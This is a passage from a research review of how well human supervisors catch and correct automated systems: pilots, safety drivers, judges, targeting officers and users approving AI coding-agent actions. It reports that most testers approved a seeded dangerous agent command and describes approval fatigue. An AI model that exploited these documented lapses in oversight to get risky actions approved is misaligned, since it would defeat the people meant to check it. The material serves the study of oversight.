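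At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously, according to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report (2011). Many were not wearing seat belts and hit the ceiling in the first dive, too early for any pilot to have prevented it. The crew could affect only the recovery and the landing, which was safe despite false warnings from several systems. It is uncertain how much the captain contributed to the recovery, because each false command from the computers lasted only a moment.

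### Hindsight and missing successes

People who know how an event ended tend to judge the decisions before it more harshly. Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney showed this in 1991 by asking 112 anaesthetists to assess the care in real cases in which a patient was harmed. They prepared two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of ratings that called the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

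A timeline encourages the same mistake, because it contains only the events that turned out to matter. At 12:31 on the day of the blackout, an operator would have seen oscillations that had faded and voltages within limits. Investigators who know that the collapse came two minutes later can easily say he should have connected more reactors. To judge his decision fairly, they have to reconstruct what was on his screens and how often similar conditions had passed without harm. The NTSB avoided one form of the problem in its 2019 work on the 737 MAX. Its chairman stressed in AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* that the agency examined the assumptions behind the design and did not analyse the actions of the pilots who died.

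Investigators may also have a stake in what they conclude. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, wrote in its account of the blackout that it had made the proper calculations for the day, that some generators had disconnected wrongly, and that others had failed to control voltage as the rules required. ENTSO-E's panel also criticised the generators, but it included the manual reactors and Spain's wide voltage limits among the causes. The panel was more independent, since experts from two unaffected grid operators led it, but its members included people from the Spanish and Portuguese operators. The two accounts closely agree on the second-by-second sequence of events, but they agree much less on who could have prevented the blackout.

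Selection bias is a harder problem because better analysis of each accident cannot remove it. Suppose crews meet a dangerous fault 50 times and save the aircraft 45 times. Investigators who study only the five crashes will find that every crew failed, although the overall success rate was 90 percent. They would also find only failures if 40 of the 50 crews had failed. Researchers therefore cannot calculate how often interventions succeed from accident reports, however many they collect.

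Accident investigations can show how an intervention fails, and that a particular failure can happen to trained people when the stakes are real. They also record a few successful interventions incidentally. The Lion Air crew's recovery is well known because the same aircraft crashed the next day, and the driver who steered around the stopped Honda in San Antonio is in the NTSB's report because the car behind hers hit the Honda.

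## Records of interventions in systems in daily use

Accident reports mostly describe interventions that failed, but companies and regulators also keep records of routine operation. These records list takeovers, approvals and overrides, and sometimes how long the person took and what happened next. They cannot show what would have happened if nobody had acted, and good estimates of that are rare.

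### Test drivers in California

Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual control. In the early years, companies also had to report how quickly the driver took over after an alert. In 2019, Francesca Favarò and her colleagues analysed 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers. Liang and colleagues report that the mean takeover time ranged from 0.83 seconds at one manufacturer to 3.10 seconds at another.

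The 1.1-second average for test drivers on public roads comes from these records. It is close to the lowest of the four company means, so most of the takeovers must have come from the companies whose drivers responded faster. If a company with slower drivers had driven more miles, the average would have been higher, even with every driver responding just as quickly. The response times also leave out some of the best interventions, because a driver who spots the problem before the car does has no alert to respond to.

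The latest reports cover more than 9 million test miles between December 2024 and November 2025, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV)'s *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). The DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) gives a total of 4,498,066 miles for the year before, about 12 percent of them without a safety driver.

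Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group critical of the industry, used the new data to single out Nuro, a company preparing a robotaxi service with Uber. Nuro's cars went 646 miles per disengagement in 2025, down from 2,044 in 2024. With 244 disengagements in one year and 103 in the other, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The cars may have become worse, but harder test streets or more cautious drivers could have produced the same drop.

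A company can report more miles per disengagement than another even though its testing is more dangerous. Suppose two companies test identical self-driving cars, and every 10,000 miles each car gets into ten situations that look doubtful, one of which would end in a crash if the driver didn't take over. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts. They do so ten times, and nobody crashes. The second tells its drivers to wait until a collision seems imminent. They take over twice, and sometimes they are too late. The first company reports 1,000 miles per disengagement, and the second reports 5,000.

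The California DMV warns that the reports are not designed for comparing companies. They leave out simulations and driving on private roads or in other states. They also leave out cars in commercial service, so when a company moves from testing to carrying passengers, its most reliable driving may no longer appear in the reports.

California has now dropped disengagement reporting, which the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says "did not provide meaningful safety insights" because it included routine and precautionary takeovers. Companies will instead report cases where a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. They must also report hard braking, collisions and immobilised vehicles, according to Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks*. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight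 and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the approval of the new rules on 28 April 2026.

The new data should make it easier to judge how reliable the cars are, but harder to judge what their drivers contribute. When a driver brakes because the car seems not to have noticed a cyclist, the car may not have malfunctioned. Some of these precautionary takeovers prevent crashes, but a company has to simulate what the car would have done next to find out which ones.

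### Owners who supervise their own cars

Companies do not have to report takeovers in the partially automated cars that people buy, so the public record consists mainly of crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, requires manufacturers to report serious crashes in which driver assistance was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact. Manufacturers must therefore report such a crash even if the driver switched off the system at the last moment.

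NHTSA's most detailed findings on this kind of supervision come from its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and had enough information to classify 467 of them. In 211 of these, the front of the car hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. For 109 frontal crashes, investigators could estimate how long the hazard had been visible, and in more than half it was five seconds or longer. Most of the drivers braked or steered less than a second before impact or not at all.

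Five seconds is roughly twice the average takeover time in experiments, so lack of time cannot explain most of these crashes. But these records, like other accident records, leave out successful interventions. In October 2025, NHTSA opened another investigation, into traffic violations by cars using Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. One aim was to assess whether drivers had enough warning and time to intervene when the car did something unexpected.

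### Remote staff

Robotaxis have no driver, but staff in a control centre can help when it is unclear how a car should proceed. They usually respond to queries from the car or suggest a path, while the car keeps driving itself. A car can wait for an answer if its lane is blocked, but it has to brake by itself if a child runs into the road.

Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed its robotaxi service, told CNBC in November 2023 that its cars sent remote staff a request for help every four to five miles, and that help sessions took up 2 to 4 percent of driving time. One assistant covered about 15 to 20 cars, and Cruise claimed that staff answered more than 98 percent of requests within three seconds. By these figures, an assistant was busy 30 to 80 percent of the time. An assistant at the upper end would have little spare time if several cars needed help at once.

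Waymo, the largest US operator, told Senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about 43 cars per assistant, though not every car is on the road at once. If all of them were, the assistants would be fully occupied when each car needed help 2.3 percent of the time. Like fan-out, this ratio is an average, so it does not show how long requests wait when many arrive together.

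On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put many traffic lights out of action. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo later wrote that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and some cars held up traffic while they waited.

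California's new autonomous vehicle rules require companies to answer calls from police, firefighters and other first responders within 30 seconds, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. A 30-second response is fast enough to move a car out of a fire engine's way but too slow to prevent a collision.

### Pilots who receive an order from the machine

Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that tracks nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the pilots to climb or descend. The advisory comes about 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest, depending on altitude. The system chooses the maneuver and the pilots carry it out, so a pilot who does something else is overriding the system.

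The system's designers assumed that pilots would begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if the system then strengthened or reversed its order. James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT Lincoln Laboratory compared this assumption with radar records from the Boston area in 2007. Only 13 percent of pilots responded as promptly and firmly as the designers had assumed. Another 63 percent moved in the right direction, but more slowly or gently, and 24 percent moved in the opposite direction.

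Some of the pilots who went the wrong way could see the other aircraft and judged that it would pass safely, and others may have been following an air traffic controller's instructions. Many advisories concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway, so most disobedience does no harm. But the two aircraft's systems coordinate their advisories, telling one crew to climb and the other to descend, so a pilot who does the opposite may steer towards the other aircraft. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after one crew followed a controller and the other followed the system.

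Radar records show what pilots did but not how many collisions they avoided. Researchers estimate that number by simulating many encounters. The Boston figures are also old and come from one area. Still, they show that the response time assumed in a design document can be far from that of trained professionals. Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond on the 737 MAX were also far from what pilots did. Since 2009, Airbus has offered an autopilot function that flies the advisory itself. With it, a prompt response no longer depends on the pilot, who can still disconnect the autopilot.

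### A system that waits for the pilot

The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-avoidance system reverses the roles, with the pilot flying and the machine intervening when the pilot has almost run out of time. The US Air Force began to install the system in 2014. It continually calculates the path the aircraft would follow in an emergency pull-up and compares that path with a digital terrain map. When the path is about to touch the ground, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls the nose up hard, then returns control to the pilot.

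Fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would switch off a system that kept interfering. The designers therefore delayed the system's response until a pilot aware of the danger would already have acted. In tests with pilots, that point was about 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to pull up. The pilot can also override the system.

In July 2019, the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credited the F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system with saving eight pilots in seven incidents, and later counts exceed ten pilots. What would have happened without the system can be estimated unusually well, because it acts only when the aircraft is heading for the ground and the pilot has a second or two left. Some of the pilots might have pulled up themselves, but probably not many. The count still deserves some suspicion because the company was reporting its own successes. It also leaves out crashes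 that the system did not prevent, for instance because an engine had failed and the aircraft could not climb.

In one save, on a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student blacked out in a hard turn and his aircraft dived. His instructor, in another F-16, repeatedly called on the radio for him to recover. The instructor had understood the problem and chosen the right action in time, but his intervention failed because he had no control over the student's aircraft. The automatic system pulled it out of the dive as the student was coming round.

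The F-16's designers made the aircraft respond automatically in the last few seconds of an emergency, whereas a car that asks its driver to take over depends on the person at that point. An automatic system does not need the time a person needs to notice and understand the danger. The approach works for the F-16 because an aircraft about to hit the ground should almost always pull up. A car heading for an obstacle may need to brake, swerve or do neither, so its designers cannot rely as much on a single manoeuvre.

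### Judges who override a risk score

In many US courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again if released before trial. The judge sees a recommendation based on this estimate and may override it. Courts record these overrides. If the judge releases someone against the recommendation, the court will learn whether that person came back, but if she detains someone despite a recommendation to release, nobody can observe what that person would have done.

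Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang addressed this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), a study of bail decisions in a large US city. The court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges see similar groups of defendants, but some release many more than others. The outcomes of defendants released by the most lenient judges therefore show much of what would have happened if stricter judges had released the people they detained. The researchers extrapolated from this pattern to estimate how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested if the judges had released everyone. They then compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants.

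About 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. These judges appear to have made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events.

This is among the best field evidence on overrides because it covers real decisions by experienced people and estimates the missing outcome. It agrees with the laboratory finding that students with ambiguous evidence overrode a good machine too often. As in the alien experiments, people also differed in ways the average doesn't show. A court that abolished overrides would prevent mistakes by most of its judges, but it would also lose the corrections made by its best ones.

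The estimate is valid only if the extrapolation from lenient judges is sound. It also counts only missed court dates and new arrests, and a judge may have other legitimate reasons to override, such as the effect of detention on a defendant's children. The researchers did not vary the time available, so they measured the effect of overrides at the court's usual pace. With longer hearings, the 90 percent of judges might make better decisions, or might use the extra time to find reasons for a bad override.

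### Seconds to approve a target

The public evidence on how long soldiers spend reviewing targets proposed by a machine is testimony, not logs. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. His sources were six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war.

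One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, approved dozens a day, and had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". The officers said that the main check was whether the target was a man, and that the army had accepted the system's output after a sample suggested that about 10 percent of its identifications were wrong. The Guardian published the same testimony but received it from Abraham, so its article is not independent confirmation.

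The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful under international law and the army's own rules. Officers could spend 20 seconds on verification even under this requirement, so the army's reply does not show how long reviews took. Records of when each officer opened and approved a file could show this, but the army has not published any.

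Twenty seconds, though long for a driver, is very little time to judge whether an intelligence file has the right man. But if the officers' account is accurate, the type of check mattered more than its length. Checking for a man's voice or name could reveal that the system had marked a woman by mistake, but even with more time it could not reveal that the system had marked a civilian man who shared a militant's nickname.

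Bloomberg reported in 2024 that a US officer using the Maven targeting system could approve up to 80 targets an hour, compared with 30 without it, or one every 45 seconds instead of every two minutes. The figures are one person's estimate and do not show whether the faster approvals were less accurate.

### How often people stop AI agents

Software logs everything a coding agent does, so the records of how people supervise these agents are larger than any of those above. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 percent of its requests to run a command or take another action, but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval.

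Anthropic suspects that many users approve requests by reflex. The approval rate alone cannot show this, because most requests are harmless. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent of commands.

The company has better evidence from a test with 1,053 paid professional testers. In each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. This was a seeded fault, an error placed on purpose to see whether the supervisor catches it. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

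Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was replacing most requests with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers also worked in an artificial environment, where they would have lost nothing if a file were destroyed. And those who got through 50 requests may have clicked quickly from the start, in which case the drop would exaggerate the effect of repetition. But even at the early rate, five in six testers approved a dangerous command.

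The drop fits a hypothesis in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that developers review requests less closely as they receive more of them in a session. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, call this loss of attention "approval fatigue" and argue that agents are designed in a way that gives users more to keep up with than they can read. Another weakness is that showing people a request does not ensure that they understand it or consider its consequences, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) concludes from research on security warnings.

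Many users stop approving individual actions as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals about 20 percent of the time, while people with 750 sessions do so more than 40 percent of the time. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rise from 5 to about 9 percent of turns, where a turn is the agent's work between a user message and the agent's next stop. In Baum and Laux's terms, these users change from a gate to a switch. The agent no longer waits for their approval, so they have to notice a problem while it is still working.

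Anthropic reads the extra interruptions as a sign of active monitoring. That is plausible, but experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that go wrong more often. Users supplied missing context or a correction in only 32 percent of interruptions. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had enough help to go on alone. A model sorted the interruptions, so the shares are approximate.

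For *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), university researchers independently collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. The table compares the study's figures for Anthropic's agent with the company's own.

| Measure | Anthropic, late 2025 to early 2026 | Baumann and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median length of a turn | 45 seconds | 20 seconds |
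| Longest one in 1,000 turns | Over 45 minutes | 55 minutes or more |
| Turns the user interrupts | 5% (new users) to 9% (experienced) | 4.5% |
| Agent stops to ask a question | More often than users interrupt on complex tasks | About 3% of turns |

Baumann and colleagues found that users stopped the work more often than the agent did, while Anthropic's figures show the opposite. Baumann's volunteers are early adopters working on public code, whereas Anthropic's figures cover all interactive users. The agent itself also changed between the two periods.

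Interruptions are a small share of the corrections people make to agents. In Baumann and colleagues' data, after the agent had stopped, users pushed back in 46 percent of turns by rejecting the result, reporting a failure or asking for a correction. The median turn lasted 20 seconds, so users often had little time to step in sooner. Late correction is fine for code that nobody has used yet, but it cannot undo a sent email or a deleted database. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8 percent of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible, and that 73 percent had some human involvement. It treats the 73 percent as an upper limit because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as having human involvement when they had none.

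The sessions contain about 2 million agent actions, such as reading a file or running a command, and 229,000 user messages, or about nine actions per message. If that average holds for the turns with interventions, users interrupt an agent roughly once every 190 actions, and either interrupt or push back about once every 17. Inside Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. These trends suggest that people had less to correct, though staff may also have learned to give clearer instructions.

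Judging by the logs, less human involvement may lead to more security vulnerabilities in code. Baumann and colleagues ran an automatic security scanner on the code that developers kept. It found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent had written nearly all of the code, 0.15 when the developer and the agent had both written some, and 0.12 when the developer had written all of it. However, developers chose how much to leave to the agent, and they may leave more to it in projects where security matters little, so the difference doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities people prevented.

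The timing of human intervention also matters, because agents' mistakes can take a long time to show. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs by teams of AI agents. Errors typically entered 18 percent of the way through a run and typically stayed hidden for another two thirds of it. In 72 percent of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but the agents seldom acted on it. A person reading the log during the run might have caught some of these errors with most of the run still to go, but nobody tested this. The percentages also need checking by hand, because they depend on the AI model's tracing.

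Some developers now put another agent between the working agents and the user. In *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust* (2026), agents translating six programs asked for help 125 times. A "user delegator" agent answered 96 of the requests and passed 29 to the user, who spent about five minutes on each. Ten of the 29 were questions about what the task required, and six came after an agent had gone off track and another agent had failed to correct it. The user depended on the delegator to recognise which requests needed a human.

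## Tests that compare outcomes with and without the human

Operating records don't show what would have happened without the human intervention. Researchers have two main ways to estimate this. They can simulate the event without the intervention, or randomly select in advance which of the machine's decisions a person may change.

### Replaying a drive without its safety driver

Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, examined 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove near Phoenix in 2019 with a trained operator at the wheel. They added 65,000 miles from 2019 and 2020 with nobody at the wheel. Whenever an operator had taken over, Waymo simulated the next few seconds as if she had not:

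1. Engineers start from the car's recorded position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. They feed the recorded sensor data to the driving software and calculate where it would have taken the car. They use the software version that was running that day, because later versions had improved as a result of these same takeovers.
2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user. If it does not, they count no contact.
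3. If the two overlap, they discard the other road user's recorded path and use a model of how that person would have reacted to the simulated car.
4. If the paths still meet, they count a contact and estimate its severity from what the car hit, the speed and the angle.

Schwall and colleagues explain the third step with an example. A car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but the operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again, so the driver behind never has to brake. If engineers replay the event without the takeover but keep the driver behind on his recorded path, he hits the slower car, although in reality he would probably have slowed down.

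The cars had 20 actual contacts, including minor ones such as a pedestrian or cyclist bumping into a stationary car. In the simulations, another 27 events would have ended in contact if the operator had not taken over, for a total of 47. The paper reports these as 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts because Waymo counted the simulated version of two actual events. In those two, the operator had already taken over, and the simulation showed a moderately worse collision without the takeover.

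One of the 20 actual contacts involved a car with nobody at the wheel, so 19 occurred in the supervised miles. Waymo estimates that there would have been 46 in those miles without the operators, or one prevented contact for about every 226,000 miles. None of the 47 actual and simulated contacts would be expected to cause life-threatening injuries, but five of the simulated ones were severe enough to set off an airbag.

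In the simulations, fewer than 0.1 percent of takeovers prevented a contact. If that share applies to these miles, the operators took over more than 27,000 times, and 27 of those takeovers prevented a contact. The total is high because Waymo counts every switch to manual driving, including routine ones.

The 46 may be slightly too high, because Waymo doesn't separately count contacts caused by a takeover. Any such contact would be among the 19, and it would not have happened without the operator. The result also applies only to operators like Waymo's, who had good driving records and special training, and whom the company monitored for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues expect them to avoid collisions better than ordinary drivers.

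### What the other driver would have done

The replay depends heavily on the model of other road users. In Waymo's model, a person reacts to unexpected events after a delay and within the limits of braking and steering. Waymo calibrated the model on real collisions and near-collisions, but for these results it used a version that gives only one response to each situation.

Modeling every driver with the same response can hide collisions. Suppose the driver behind has to react within 2 seconds, and the typical driver takes 1 second. A model with a single response finds no collisions in 100 such events. But if response times are lognormal with a median of 1 second and a log standard deviation of 0.5, about eight of the 100 drivers react too late. The model overcounts collisions when drivers have slightly less time than its response takes, because it counts a collision every time, even though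 many real drivers would have avoided it.

Some cases also need a judgement about a particular person. One of the five airbag-level contacts involved a driver coming the wrong way late at night. In the simulation, the Waymo car stopped and the other car hit it at 29 mph. That result depends on Waymo's reasonable but uncheckable assumption, based on the circumstances, that the driver was impaired or exhausted and would not have swerved.

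Schwall and colleagues acknowledge errors in both directions and suggest giving each collision a probability instead of a yes or no. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says the company uses both kinds of human model and tests its simulation's assumptions about its own cars on closed courses. These tests cannot show how a member of the public would behave when surprised.

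Later work has improved the models of human drivers, though not always to answer the same question. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) compares the software with a model of a driver whose eyes are on the road. The modelled driver takes longer to respond when the conflict builds up more gradually. Waymo can make the benchmark stricter by shortening all the response times, which is much like choosing a faster group of drivers. The comparison shows whether the software avoids collisions as well as an attentive driver would, but not how much a human supervising the software would improve outcomes.

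Other simulations still use fixed paths. In *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (2025), the other vehicle follows a fixed route whatever the automated car does. Even simulated road users that are meant to react can be unrealistic. *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors* (2026) compares simulated crashes with real ones, in which people mostly brake before impact. In two earlier crash-generation programs, road users showed little emergency response just before the collision. Engineers who replayed takeovers with such passive road users would find too many crashes and credit the safety drivers with preventing them.

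Replay can also help explain why someone took over. *DRARL* (2025) sorts 2,843 disengagements by type and rebuilds representative cases in a simulator. The disengagements include "casual" ones with no identifiable reason and ones where the driving policy was not at fault. *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) restarts a simulation one reaction time before a failure to see whether a different decision could have avoided it. Researchers could restart from earlier and earlier moments to find the last one at which a human intervention would have worked.

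### The risk ratio in aircraft collision avoidance

Since the 1980s, aviation researchers have used simulations to test collision-avoidance systems, which tell pilots to climb or descend. They generate many encounters between pairs of aircraft from an encounter model, a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come close to each other, usually based on radar data. They simulate each encounter twice, once with the system and once without it, and count near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

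The risk ratio is:

risk ratio = probability of a near-collision with the system / probability without it

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, simulated 500,000 encounters between aircraft, using a model built on nine months of US radar data. Without TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that most airliners carry, about 3 encounters in 1,000 led to a near-collision. The table gives the results for version 7.1 as percentages of that rate. "Unresolved" near-collisions happen with or without the system, and "induced" ones happen only with it.

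| Situation | Risk ratio | Unresolved | Induced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both crews follow their advisories | 1.59% | 1.28% | 0.31% |
| One crew ignores its advisory | 9.61% | 5.34% | 4.27% |

The risk ratio measures the combined benefit of the system and its pilots. To isolate one crew's contribution, we have to keep both aircraft equipped with the system and compare the two rows. Out of every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen without the system, 96 remain if one crew ignores its advisory and 16 if both crews comply. Ignoring the advisory therefore makes a near-collision six times as likely.

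The simulated crew never looks outside before ignoring the advisory, so the simulation doesn't show that every override by a real pilot is harmful.

The size of the effect also depends on the airspace. With an older European encounter model, in which more aircraft are climbing or descending, the risk ratio is 2.0 percent if both crews comply and 20.2 percent if one does not respond. One unresponsive crew then leaves 182 additional near-collisions per 1,000 instead of 80.

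### Pilots who respond late or wrongly

Espindle and colleagues simulated only crews who ignored the advisory and crews who followed the international standard, which is to wait 5 seconds and then accelerate up or down at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. A simple calculation shows what happens between these extremes. Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same height, 25 seconds from their closest approach. One crew gets an order to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and the other aircraft stays level.

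| Delay before the climb begins | Vertical separation at closest approach |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 461 feet |
| 10 seconds | 336 feet |
| 15 seconds | 211 feet |
| 20 seconds | 86 feet |

Each second of delay reduces vertical separation by 25 feet, but the crew avoids a near-collision as long as it starts to climb within about 19 seconds. After that, the effect of responding in this encounter drops suddenly to zero. Over thousands of encounters with different geometries, the drops come at different times, so the average effect declines smoothly.

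A wrong response can be worse than none. Suppose two aircraft are at the same height, and the first crew is ordered to climb and the second to descend. If both crews comply after 5 seconds, the aircraft end up 922 feet apart vertically. If the second crew does nothing, the aircraft end up 461 feet apart. If the second crew climbs at the same rate as the first, the aircraft stay at the same height.

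ACAS X, the designated successor to TCAS, treats the pilot's delay in responding as random when it calculates which advice is best. In a simplified example, Katz and colleagues show that the best policy gives no advice in some situations where a collision is imminent, because neither climbing nor descending would prevent it and the pilot's response can no longer affect the outcome.

Pilots' responses also vary with the situation. In *Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to Collision Avoidance System Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss used radar recordings of tens of thousands of encounters to estimate how likely pilots were to comply with an advisory in different circumstances. They counted a pilot as complying if the aircraft was climbing or descending in the right direction at 400 feet per minute or more within 15 seconds. Simulations that used the same average compliance for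 every encounter underestimated the collision risk.

Suppose half of all encounters carry a risk of 2 in 1,000 if the pilot ignores the advisory, and the other half a risk of 10 in 1,000. Pilots comply 80 percent of the time in the safer half and 40 percent in the more dangerous half, and complying always removes the risk. The true overall risk is 3.2 in 1,000. A model that applies the average compliance rate of 60 percent to every encounter gives only 2.4 in 1,000. A simulation of any human supervisor could underestimate risk in the same way if people fail most often where failure does the most harm.

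### Assigning human review at random

In a randomised trial of human review, a computer randomly sends some of the machine's decisions to a reviewer and lets the others take effect directly. Apart from the review, the two groups of cases differ only by chance, so the difference in their results estimates the effect of the review. Because the reviewers are real, researchers do not need to model the human response.

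The comparison has to include every case assigned to review, even those where the reviewer accepted the machine's decision. Comparing overridden cases with accepted ones would be misleading, because reviewers tend to override cases that look unusual.

In a related trial published in 2023, Kosuke Imai and his colleagues randomly decided whether a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, would see an algorithm's risk assessment before making a bail decision. Seeing it had little overall effect on the decisions. Because a judge decided every case, the trial directly measures the effect of the algorithm's advice on judges' decisions rather than the effect of human review.

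The researchers needed further analysis to find out what the judge adds to the algorithm, because the algorithm had not released or detained anyone on its own. They could estimate only a range for some of the missing results. In a later paper, they concluded that the algorithm alone generally did worse than the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found the opposite for most judges in another city, but they studied a different algorithm and scored the decisions differently. A trial that randomised whether a judge reviewed each case would need fewer assumptions, but few courts would let an algorithm detain people without a judge.

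To test whether adding a person helps, it is enough to compare two groups of cases, one decided by the machine alone and one decided by the machine and a person together. Gaube and colleagues describe a more demanding goal, "synergy", in which the person and the machine together do better than either alone. Testing for synergy requires a third group of cases that people decide without the machine.

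If a trial randomly assigns half of the cases to skip human review, the reviewers have twice as long for each remaining case, and the trial measures a more careful review than the company normally gets. Researchers can keep the workload constant by replacing the missing cases with old ones whose results no longer matter.

Where delay is harmless, a company can also randomise the time allowed for review. For example, a company that pays refunds once a day could give reviewers 30 seconds, 2 minutes or 10 minutes per refund and still issue all refunds at the same hour, so that only the time for review differs. Researchers should compare the refunds by the time limit, not by the time reviewers used, because hard cases take longer. Each reviewer should have the same limit for a whole week, since people who have worked under time pressure may keep hurrying afterwards.

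### Seeded faults and stop drills

Real errors are often rare, and some go unnoticed, so researchers can seed faults to create cases with a known answer. Airports, for example, use software that inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage, then tells the screener straight away that the threat was fictional.

Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, proposes similar tests for people who oversee AI systems that write, defend and test software. An organisation would track over time what share of the seeded faults reviewers catch, and would also test reviewers without the machine's help to see whether they had kept their skills. It would compare how often they override the machine with how often the machine is wrong, because a reviewer who never overrides a machine that sometimes makes mistakes isn't really reviewing. Ghanem reports no results from these tests.

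Seeded faults may be easier to catch than real ones. Ghanem's measure of this problem, adapted to a human reviewer, divides the share of the machine's own errors she misses by the share of seeded faults she misses. Suppose she misses 20 percent of the seeded faults but 40 percent of the machine's own errors, perhaps because the machine's explanations make its errors sound plausible. The ratio is then 2. If the machine is wrong in 2 percent of cases, her results on seeded faults would suggest that she lets through 4 errors per 1,000 decisions, but she actually lets through 8. To measure the ratio, someone has to audit a random sample of accepted decisions thoroughly enough to find the errors she missed.

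Seeding also makes errors more common than in ordinary work, which can reverse the apparent net effect. Suppose a reviewer catches 80 percent of errors and wrongly overrides 2 percent of good decisions. If one case in five contains an error, she corrects 160 errors in 1,000 cases and spoils 16 good decisions. If one case in 50 contains an error, as in ordinary work, she corrects 16 and spoils about 20. Researchers therefore have to measure the two rates separately and recalculate the net effect using the real frequency of errors.

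This correction is still incomplete, because people search less well when faults are rare. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues, volunteers looking for tools in cluttered images missed 7 percent of them when half of the images contained one, and 30 percent when only one image in 100 did. Participants who expect faults may therefore catch a far larger share of them than people in ordinary service. Researchers can estimate the difference by testing a smaller group for much longer, with faults as rare as they are in practice.

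A stop drill tests whether people can halt a system in time. Ghanem recommends timing the halt in regular exercises and checking that it takes less time than serious harm could take to occur. The clock should start at the first usable sign of trouble and stop when the machine's last action ends, not when someone presses the button. At Knight Capital, for instance, most of the loss came after staff first tried a remedy.

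Drills should be unannounced, and observers should note when the person noticed the problem, decided to act and gave the command, so that the organisation knows how long each step took. They should also check that the system is safe after it stops. Even if staff halt the system in time in all 20 drills, the true failure rate could be as high as 14 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level.

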